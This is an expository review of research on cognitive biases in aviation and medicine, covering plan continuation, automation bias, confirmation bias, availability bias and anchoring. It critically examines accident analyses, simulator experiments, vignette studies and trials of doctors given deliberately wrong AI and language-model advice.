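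Two of the researchers, Berman and Dismukes, summarised the results in *Pressing the Approach* (2006), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation. They concluded that almost all experienced pilots would be vulnerable to similar decisions and errors. They found plan continuation bias, or sticking with an outdated plan, in at least nine of the 19 accidents.

In one of the nine, at Little Rock in 1999, a thunderstorm reached the airport as an American Airlines crew was approaching to land. Controllers reported shifting winds, gusts and heavy rain one after another, and the pilots changed runways and then the type of approach, but they did not give up the landing. They also forgot to arm the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft brake after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the runway, and 11 people died, including the captain.

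At Burbank in 2000, controllers brought a Southwest Airlines flight in too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet above the runway, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The first officer saw that it was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft touched down more than 40 knots above its target speed, broke through a fence and crossed a street. The captain later said he had no idea how fast it was going.

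The captain's account shows how broad the label is, since it can cover both a pilot who wrongly judges a known speed acceptable and one who is too busy to read the speed. Berman and Dismukes describe how these problems make each other worse. Persisting with a bad approach creates more work, and an overloaded crew stops asking whether the approach will succeed. Both crews also made errors unrelated to bias. In Dismukes, *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, which covers a longer period, forgetting a routine step was pivotal in five of 27 accidents, including the one at Little Rock. The pilots were highly experienced and had carried out the forgotten steps on thousands of earlier flights.

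Nearly two-thirds of the 19 accidents involved a situation that required a rapid response, such as a false stall warning just after take-off, and surprise left the crew little time to think. Such situations were more common than plan continuation.

Berman and Dismukes also explain how experience could make plan continuation bias worse. A pilot who departs from a procedure usually lands safely, and each safe landing makes the next departure seem less risky. A go-around always uses extra time and fuel, while continuing carries only a small chance of disaster. Pilots may therefore learn from thousands of flights that continuing usually works. This fits Walmsley's finding that pilots with more than 1,000 hours chose slightly fewer reasons to turn back than less experienced pilots did. But the NASA team had no novices to compare, and a set of 19 accidents cannot show whether the tendency grows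 with flying hours.

Explaining an accident by bias can also be circular. In October 2019 a PenAir flight ran off the runway at Unalaska, Alaska, and a passenger died. The captain had landed with a tailwind above the manufacturer's limit, a decision that investigators called "indicative of plan continuation bias" in the NTSB's *Maintenance Error Leads to Fatal Runway Overrun Accident* (2021). If the only sign of the bias is the decision to continue, citing the bias does not explain the decision. Even when a crew's decision is biased, it may not be the main cause of the crash. This aircraft also had wrongly wired brake sensors, which led to the loss of effective braking on three of its four main wheels.

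### The flights that ended safely

Finding a bias in nine of 19 accidents is weak evidence of its effect unless one knows how often crews show the same bias and land safely. If half of all crews press on in bad conditions, about half of the accidents would be expected to involve pressing on even if it did no harm.

Airlines define a stable approach by limits on speed, descent rate and alignment, and require a go-around if an approach is still unstable below a set height. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of these to a landing. In every million approaches, crews therefore continue about 33,000 to 39,000 that they are required to abandon, and the great majority of these end without an accident.

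Pressing on is therefore normal in airline flying, which supports the NASA team's claim that almost any crew might have done what the accident crews did, and weakens the case that these crews were unusually biased. Blajev and Curtis cite an earlier analysis of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents, in which 17% of the crews had started a go-around. The rate on unstable approaches in general is 3% to 5%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since some of the 76 approaches may have been stable and the events date from 1984 to 1997. Still, the figures are no evidence that crews who had accidents were more reluctant to go around than other crews.

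Dismukes and colleagues make a similar point about weather. A study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that crews quite often fly through storm cells on approach, and other aircraft may have landed without difficulty a minute or two before an accident. More than 1% of 16,000 recorded flights arrived too high or too fast, as the Southwest crew did. The NASA team noted that there was little data on whether accident crews had behaved unusually.

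Continuing an unstable approach is not always a mistake, because go-arounds carry their own risks. Crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. If every crew with an unstable approach went around, and that rate stayed the same, there would be about 3,500 such outcomes in every million approaches. Blajev and Curtis conclude that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier, and they suspect that the existing criteria require go-arounds on some approaches that pose very little risk.

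The researchers also surveyed 2,340 pilots, with a median of 10,000 flying hours, and found that they too considered the criteria unrealistic. Many who continue may therefore know that they are breaking a rule and think it too strict. That could be overconfidence or sound judgment about the risk, but it differs from the unconscious failure to revise a plan that Dismukes and colleagues describe.

The benefit of going around is also uncertain. Blajev and Curtis estimate that it could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have multiplied the 65% of accidents that occur during approach and landing by the 83% of those that a go-around could have prevented. In one passage, however, the 83% refers only to accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway, which make up 33% of the total. On that reading, going around could prevent about 27% of all accidents. Both estimates rely on judgments made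 after the accidents about whether a go-around would have prevented them.

Knowing the outcome can distort such judgments. Dismukes and colleagues warn that hindsight makes it obvious what a crew should have done. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a patient's diagnosis was reached and to pick out the biases from a list. Half of the accounts had endings that implied the diagnosis was right, and half had endings that implied it was wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also showed little agreement on which biases were present.

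Accident investigators have much more evidence than a short written case provides. At Presque Isle they had the cockpit recording, the flight data and the beam's measured error, which left little doubt about what the pilots said or where the aircraft went. The cause of the captain's mistake is far less certain. If a gust of wind had pushed the aircraft back over the runway, nobody would have investigated her reasoning, even though it would have been the same.

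### False alarms in the simulator

A simulator avoids much of this problem, because every crew meets the same event and the experimenters know in advance which response is right. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Automation bias can lead a pilot to miss a problem because an automated aid gave no alert (an omission error) or to follow a wrong instruction from the aid (a commission error).

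Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a false engine-fire warning on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down when the warning appeared. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that leaving the engine running would be safer if there were no other signs.

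The pilots accepted the rule and could state it, but they did not apply it when the alarm went off, so the usual dispute about the right answer hardly arises. They may have responded as they did because fire warnings are usually genuine and pilots learn to act on them quickly. If so, their training had taught them to trust the message more than they believed they should.

Mosier and colleagues also found that, when explaining their decisions, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believes there is a fire may later recall other signs of it. In interviews after accidents, crews can therefore sincerely report evidence that never existed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may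 simply have been more careful.

These results do not show how much the automation contributed, because a pilot without it might also have shut down the engine. Aviation Today reports a separate experiment in which 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with electronic checklists that automatically sensed the aircraft's state.

Skitka made the comparison more carefully in *Automation*, a report to NASA, but with students. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple computer simulation, half of them with an automated aid that gave prompts. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although Skitka had told them that their gauges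 were always right and that the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, so relying on it improved overall performance even though it produced new errors.

In another experiment, Skitka asked whether people follow wrong instructions because they do not look at the other instruments or because they look and give them too little weight. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a failure in the other. She told them how reliable each source was, and on average they followed the more reliable one, with no preference for the computer. She concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check. This is a reasonable inference, although pilots in a cockpit are not given the reliability of each source as a percentage. Her distinction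 also separates the engine-fire pilots, who probably acted before looking further, from the captain at Presque Isle, who saw the tower and explained it away.

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch the first one's errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. There was no significant difference in either type of error. The second student in each pair also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties and may have left little attention for the instruments. A parallel NASA study tested professional pilots only in two-person crews. These crews still made errors, so a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison and could not show whether a second pilot reduces it.

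The students made fewer commission errors after learning about these errors in advance, averaging 2.59 out of six against 3.84 with ordinary instructions. Their omission errors did not change. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which is compatible with a modest reduction like the one in Skitka's study.

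Rank may also limit what a co-pilot can do. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis at City, University of London, found that most serious airline events between 2000 and 2020 occurred with the captain flying and the co-pilot monitoring. Co-pilots may hesitate to correct a captain, as the one at Burbank did. But captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, which would produce the same pattern even if co-pilots always spoke up. At Presque Isle the co-pilot was flying, and he said that he could not see the runway.

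## Do doctors hold on to a first diagnosis?

Doctors usually have one or two diagnoses in mind soon after meeting a patient, and these guide which questions they ask and which tests they order. If the first idea is wrong, it can lead them astray at every later step. Psychologists use short written cases to test how doctors handle this. As in a flight simulator, the researchers already know the right answer.

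### What psychiatrists chose to read

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students the case of a 65-year-old retired accountant who had taken an overdose of sleeping pills. He described himself as a happy person who had lately been sad and often close to tears. Participants had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease, which was the right answer. The researchers had written the case to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression.

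Participants then saw brief summaries of 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each disease, and could ask for the full text of as many as they liked. The summaries were equally persuasive on both sides, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. Participants then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers called a search confirmatory if the participant asked for more items supporting their first diagnosis than opposing it.

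| Search | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis | Students | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 10 (13%) | 70% | 19 (25%) | 63% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 47% | 33 (44%) | 27% |
| Disconfirmatory | 33 (44%) | 27% | 23 (31%) | 26% |

Mendel and colleagues conclude that about one psychiatrist in eight showed confirmation bias. But participants read about eight of the 12 items on average, and someone who picked eight at random would count as a confirmatory searcher about 27% of the time. Neither group of participants exceeded that rate. On average, the psychiatrists asked for more items against their diagnosis (4.6) than in favour of it (3.8).

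The error rates are more informative, although the 70% represents only seven psychiatrists out of ten. Those who mostly read evidence for depression usually stayed with that diagnosis. Part of the reason is that the full texts favoured Alzheimer's, so reading against the first diagnosis was bound to help. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that the same habit could have led doctors away from a correct first diagnosis. The participants also chose what to read, so one-sided reading may not have caused the errors. A psychiatrist who was already sure of depression may have both read less about Alzheimer's and been harder to persuade.

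Biased search also accounts for few of the mistakes. Of the 31 psychiatrists who wrongly diagnosed depression, 24 had asked for at least as much evidence against it as for it. The mistake affected the treatment they recommended. None of the 31 recommended a drug for dementia, while 93% of the psychiatrists who reached the right diagnosis did.

Experience seems to have reduced one-sided searching a little. Psychiatrists with fewer years in the profession more often searched for information that would confirm their first diagnosis (the correlation with experience was −0.30). Mendel and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Krems and Zierer in which novices also held on to a wrong assumption for longer than experts did. But the psychiatrists averaged only six years of practice, and their searches did not differ significantly from the students'. 41% of the psychiatrists and 36% of the students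 ended with the wrong diagnosis.

Doctors look more one-sided when they have to think of the questions themselves. In *On the use of positive test strategies*, 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists read two cases and wrote down what they would ask to test their first impressions. They wrote far more confirming than disconfirming questions, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Klayman and Ha's argument implies that this need not be a mistake, since a patient can answer no to a confirming question. The supervisors considered more alternative diagnoses than their less experienced colleagues. That may be the more useful habit, because a doctor who never thinks of Alzheimer's will not ask about memory.

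### Cases that resemble a recent one

A doctor's first diagnosis can also come from a previous patient's case. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede and colleagues (2010) tested whether seeing one case misleads doctors when they diagnose a similar one soon afterwards. In Rotterdam, 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) first judged whether a given diagnosis was right in each of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases as quickly and accurately as they could. Four of the new cases resembled diseases they had just seen but were something else.

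The second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the four look-alikes and 2.19 on the other cases. They mistakenly gave the earlier diagnosis about twice as often when they had recently encountered it. According to Health Imaging's summary of the paper, one earlier case of a disease was enough to produce the effect. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the other cases.

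Mamede and colleagues attribute the difference to how doctors' reasoning changes with practice. A beginner has few past patients to remember, so has to work through the findings. A more experienced doctor increasingly recognises an illness by its resemblance to earlier cases, which is fast and usually right. But relying on resemblance makes a doctor more likely to be misled by a recent case that happens to look similar. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* quotes the researchers' suggestion that doctors with many years of practice may be even more susceptible.

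That suggestion goes well beyond the data. The two groups were a year apart in training, and neither was more accurate overall. The explanation also fits only half of the result. It predicts that a recent case should not affect beginners, but they did better on cases that resembled one, and the evidence for this benefit was almost as strong as the evidence for the bias. With 18 people in each group, either difference could be partly luck.

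Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. But in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) used the 2010 method on 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, in their first to sixth years of training, and found that residents gave the earlier diagnosis no more often after seeing it than without seeing it. This study had more than three times as many residents as the 2010 experiment, so the effect is probably smaller, or more dependent on the particular cases, than the first result suggested.

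In the final stage of the 2010 experiment, the residents went back to the look-alike cases. They listed the findings for and against their first diagnosis, the findings they would expect but could not see, and the alternatives. Scores rose from 1.55 to 2.03 among the second-years and from 2.03 to 2.31 among the first-years. The residents could correct many of their errors without learning anything new, so they must already have had some of the knowledge they needed. In an editorial on the study, Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center objected that the researchers had ignored the extra time this review takes. They also asked how a doctor can tell when a useful shortcut has become a bias.

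### A colleague's suggestion

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis from a family doctor, a nurse or an ambulance crew. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 residents eight written cases, each preceded by a suggested diagnosis. Four suggestions were right and four were plausible but wrong, such as Legionnaires' disease for a patient with ordinary bacterial pneumonia. The residents had 75 seconds to read each case and agree or disagree with the suggestion.

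The residents accepted about 80% of the right diagnoses suggested to them. The paper reports that they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores imply about 41%. By either figure, they were worse at rejecting wrong diagnoses than at accepting right ones. The researchers expected residents to become more trusting after four right suggestions in a row and more sceptical after four wrong ones, but the order made no difference.

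In a pilot study, fifteen other residents diagnosed the same cases in the same time without any suggestions. They got 82% right on the cases that later carried wrong suggestions, whereas the residents in the main study rejected those suggestions only 59% of the time. On the cases that later carried right suggestions, the pilot group got 70% right. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, and right ones raised it by about 10. At those rates, accepting suggestions this readily helps patients overall if more than about 70% of suggestions are right. The comparison is rough, because agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than naming one and the pilot group was small.

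In most hospitals a colleague's suggestion is probably right more than half the time, so giving it some weight is reasonable, as it was with the forecasts in Walmsley's experiment. The residents did not know that half of the suggestions would be wrong, and nobody told them which ones they had judged correctly, so they had little reason to become more suspicious.

### Wrong advice from a machine

Doctors increasingly get such suggestions from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can make the advice wrong on purpose, as the NASA team did with the false engine-fire warning, and count how often doctors follow it.

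In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating from what they were told was an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

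| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's advice was right. Experience made a clear difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Because the comparison is between right and wrong advice, it does not separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones. It also does not show what would happen with a system that is wrong less than 30% of the time.

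Recent trials have used language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

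The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's advice contained errors in only three of six cases, so the loss on those cases must have been about twice as large if the other three were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger again. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

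Some of that loss was avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI a similar task with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw signals showing how far to trust each answer scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The signals came with no further medical teaching, so at least some of the doctors without them could have done better with what they already knew.

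The way a model presents its answer matters a good deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

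When the bare diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists' answer matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they matched the wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases. With the list of five, they matched the wrong first entry in 63% to 80% of cases. Medical teachers recommend such lists as a defence against settling on one diagnosis too early, but a list from someone else may look complete, and the reader may stop thinking about what it omits. The result rests on few cases, because GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven of the 20 lists. The cases it got wrong also differed somewhat between formats. Spitzer and colleagues found that the formats had largely similar effects on radiologists with more and less than 12 years in radiology.

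A doctor whose diagnosis matches wrong advice may not have followed it, because a misleading case can lead the doctor and the machine to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a relevant comparison from consultations in which an AI system suggested diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of cases if the doctor had seen it and in 40.4% if the doctor had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, and the 16.5-point difference could be chance (P = .09).

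Experienced doctors seem to resist machine advice more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that experts, and people more confident in their own ability, were less likely to follow wrong advice. But doctors who resist all advice will also resist wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed photographs of the eardrum before and after seeing an AI system's answer. When the two disagreed, professors switched to the system's answer 66% of the time, junior residents 80% and senior residents 84%. The system was usually right, and 379 of the 395 diagnoses that doctors changed to match it were correct. When professors kept their own diagnosis, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases. Their greater scepticism would have protected them from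 a bad system, but with this one it made them miss correct diagnoses.

Doctors can also fail to notice that advice is wrong even when they see its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience to treat 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each patient's outcome immediately.

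The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The labels would therefore appear to be right, even though the difference comes entirely from how often the doctors used the drug. To find this out, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, and on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

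The doctors followed a positive test strategy, using the drug where they expected it to work, as a good doctor would with a real patient. In doing so, they produced the evidence that seemed to support the label. Anonymous internet users had done the same in the researchers' earlier version of the task. Medical training did not obviously protect the doctors, although the experiment did not compare the two groups directly. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise this.

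### Why nobody knows how common these biases are

*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 doctors. Every study found at least one bias or a personality trait, such as discomfort with uncertainty, that affected decisions. In the three studies that covered the most biases, rates of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% and rates of availability bias from 7.8% to 75.6%.

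The figures vary partly because some researchers counted doctors and others counted cases. If a doctor anchors on 5.9% of cases, independently from one case to the next, the chance of anchoring at least once in 35 cases is 1 − 0.941³⁵, or about 88%. The lowest and highest figures for anchoring could therefore describe the same doctors, one as a rate per case and the other as the share of doctors who anchor at least once.

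The studies also gathered their material in different ways. The figure of 88% comes from 41 residents' written accounts of diagnostic errors, which the researchers searched for signs of bias. One would expect to find the most bias in accounts of errors, and readers detect more of it when they know that a diagnosis was wrong, as the physicians in Zwaan's study did. By contrast, a study of pathologists diagnosing skin biopsies found most of the biases it examined in fewer than 10% of cases. Saposnik and colleagues report that 60% of the studies defined biases by interpreting participants' comments, with no common measure, and they rated 12 of the 20 studies as low in quality. They conclude that the true prevalence is unknown.

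The researchers had chosen situations in which they expected a bias, so it is also less impressive that every study found one. Only two of the 20 studies measured effects on patients, and both concerned doctors' tolerance of uncertainty, not anchoring or confirmation bias. Some fields still have little evidence. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, searched for work on biases in emergency and intensive care and found 16 articles, of which nine were primary research and only two reported on confirmation bias.

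### Missing knowledge or biased reasoning?

The psychologist Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues argue that most diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge, not bias. The evidence usually cited against them is a review of 100 diagnostic errors in American hospitals, in which researchers attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge and the vast majority to flawed reasoning.

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* why such a review cannot show whether a mistake came from bias or from a lack of knowledge. In one of the review's cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose white blood cell count was high because of a bone-marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving too much weight to one finding. But a doctor who did not know that the disorder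 could raise the count would have made the same mistake, and the record might not show the difference.

Norman's side also argues that if errors came from hasty shortcuts, quick diagnoses would be worse. Norman and others found that faster diagnoses were right as often as slower ones, or more often. The faster doctors in those studies may have been better doctors, but Staal and colleagues compared each resident's own cases and still found that correct diagnoses were faster, taking 115 seconds on average against 129 for wrong ones. These results weaken the claim that speed causes error. They are weaker evidence on whether slowing down would help, because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and more often diagnosed correctly, and a doctor might still do better by spending longer on a hard one.

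Experiments designed to create bias give a rough idea of how much error it adds. In the Wikipedia study, the average score was 0.30 below perfect on ordinary cases and 0.44 below on cases designed to mislead. In the 2010 experiment, second-year residents lost 45% of the available marks on ordinary cases and 61% on the look-alikes. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the error on the misleading cases would therefore have occurred without the planted idea. That supports Norman's view that bias is not the main problem, although other biases, rather than ignorance, could have caused some of the remaining errors.

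The two explanations may also be less opposed than the dispute suggests. In a 2020 experiment, Mamede and colleagues had 62 residents judge a set of cases and then diagnose new ones, half of which resembled diseases they had just seen. Afterwards they tested how well each resident knew the findings that separate the look-alike diseases. Residents who knew less mistakenly gave the earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.97 out of four look-alike cases, compared with 0.35 for those who knew more. On cases that did not resemble anything recent, the two groups made this mistake about equally often (0.61 and 0.52).

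The knowledgeable residents avoided the error without being more careful than the others. Both groups spent almost the same time on the look-alikes, about 79 seconds each, and both took slightly longer over them than over the other cases, as if something had made them hesitate. The residents who knew which finding to look for could act on that hesitation. Mamede and colleagues did not assign this knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may also have differed in other ways. Trials that teach it beforehand are therefore a stronger test. The two groups had practised for almost the same time, 3.3 and 3.5 years on average, so a study that measured only experience would not have distinguished them.

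## Do biases show up in records of real medical decisions?

Written cases show what doctors do when a researcher is trying to mislead them and a wrong answer harms nobody. Hospital records cover real decisions by thousands of doctors, but the right decision for each patient is seldom clear from them. Researchers therefore pick a detail that should not affect treatment, such as whether a patient fell ill just before or just after a birthday, and compare patients who differ in that detail but are otherwise alike. If doctors treat the two groups differently, at least one group is getting the wrong amount of treatment, even if nobody can say which.

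The inference fails if the detail carries information about the patient after all, or if the two groups differ in some other way the records omit. The samples are also large enough to reveal effects too small to matter to most patients.

### A triage note that mentions heart failure

Worsening heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, often causes shortness of breath. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill, also causes it. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined how a few words written before the doctor sees the patient affect how doctors look for a clot.

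One study used records from 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. At these hospitals, a triage nurse writes down the reason for each emergency visit before a doctor sees the patient. The sample was 108,019 visits for shortness of breath by patients already diagnosed with heart failure. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of these visits, or about 4,400.

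The researchers adjusted for age, sex, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for clots, and compared patients seen by the same doctor.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average wait for that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Patients given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
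| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot and took longer to test those they did test. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often. People with heart failure often have a high result whether or not they also have a clot, so the test does little to rule one out.

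The last row of the table is the most important. If the note had been good evidence that a clot was unlikely, these patients would have had fewer clots. They had about as many, but doctors found them later.

### Did the note tell the doctors anything?

Patients whose nurses' notes mentioned heart failure had more severe disease and fewer risk factors for clots than the other patients. The analysis could adjust only for what the records contain, which includes four of the seven items in the standard score for clot risk. A nurse may also have known that a patient's heart failure often flared up. A matched sample, in which the two groups were much more alike, gave similar but less precise results.

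The evidence on later diagnoses is less precise than the similar percentages suggest. The confidence interval includes a clot rate up to a fifth lower in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure than in the others. That is still a smaller drop than the one in testing, although doctors need not reduce testing in proportion to risk. Some of the clots diagnosed within 30 days may also have formed after the visit. Sicker patients spend more time in bed, which promotes clots, so later clots could have hidden a lower risk on arrival.

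Ly and colleagues also raise the possibility that patients who blame their heart failure say so to both the nurse and the doctor. The doctor would then be responding to the patient rather than the note. The result would be the same, because these patients had about as many clots as the others.

The delay affected few people. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed a clot in the emergency department in 0.05% of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure, or about two patients. At the rate for the other visits, they would have diagnosed about eleven. Even when the note did not mention heart failure, about four-fifths of the clots were found only after the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

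Scott Aberegg and a co-author, Graham, challenged the study in a letter to the journal, partly over the word "anchoring". In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research had dealt with numerical anchors and that controlled experiments on diagnoses would be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that anchoring in its original sense does not require the first piece of information to be relevant, while medical writers also apply the word to triage labels. The paper distinguishes anchors, which shift the starting point of a judgment, from confirmation bias, which changes the search for evidence. Doctors who order fewer tests for a clot and more for heart failure have changed their search, so the result fits confirmation bias at least as well as anchoring.

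### Testing after a recent clot

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, had earlier studied whether doctors at the same hospitals test more often for a clot after finding one in another patient. The data covered 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath. Doctors tested 9.0% of patients on average. In the ten days after diagnosing a clot, their testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before, or about one extra test for every 72 patients.

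Diagnosing a collapsed lung did not have this effect, and diagnosing a clot did not lead doctors to order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. The patients' ages and measured risk of a clot did not change. Fear of being sued is an unlikely explanation, because patients cannot sue Veterans Affairs doctors for malpractice in civil court.

The design may have produced much of the rise by itself, however. As Ly notes, the period before each clot diagnosis contains no other clot diagnoses by definition. Doctors diagnosed a clot in 1.2% of all patients. If they had tested everyone they diagnosed, the testing rate among the remaining patients would be

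(9.0 − 1.2) / (100 − 1.2) = 7.9%.

A period chosen for having no diagnoses would therefore show a testing rate about 1.1 points lower than an ordinary period, even if no doctor changed their behaviour. The comparisons with collapsed lungs, thyroid tests and X-rays could not reveal this.

The timing also raises doubts. Ly concludes that the increase does not persist beyond ten days, but estimates that testing was 0.87 points higher on average in the 60 days after the diagnosis than in the 60 days before. A rise of 1.4 points that vanished after ten days would average only about 0.2 points over 60 days. The 0.87-point average fits a steady gap created by the study's design better than a brief change in doctors' behaviour.

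Even if the rise in testing is real, it may not be a mistake, because Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were unnecessary or doctors had been testing too little before. These records support availability bias less strongly than the size of the sample suggests, and the experiments with written cases also had mixed results.

### The 80th birthday

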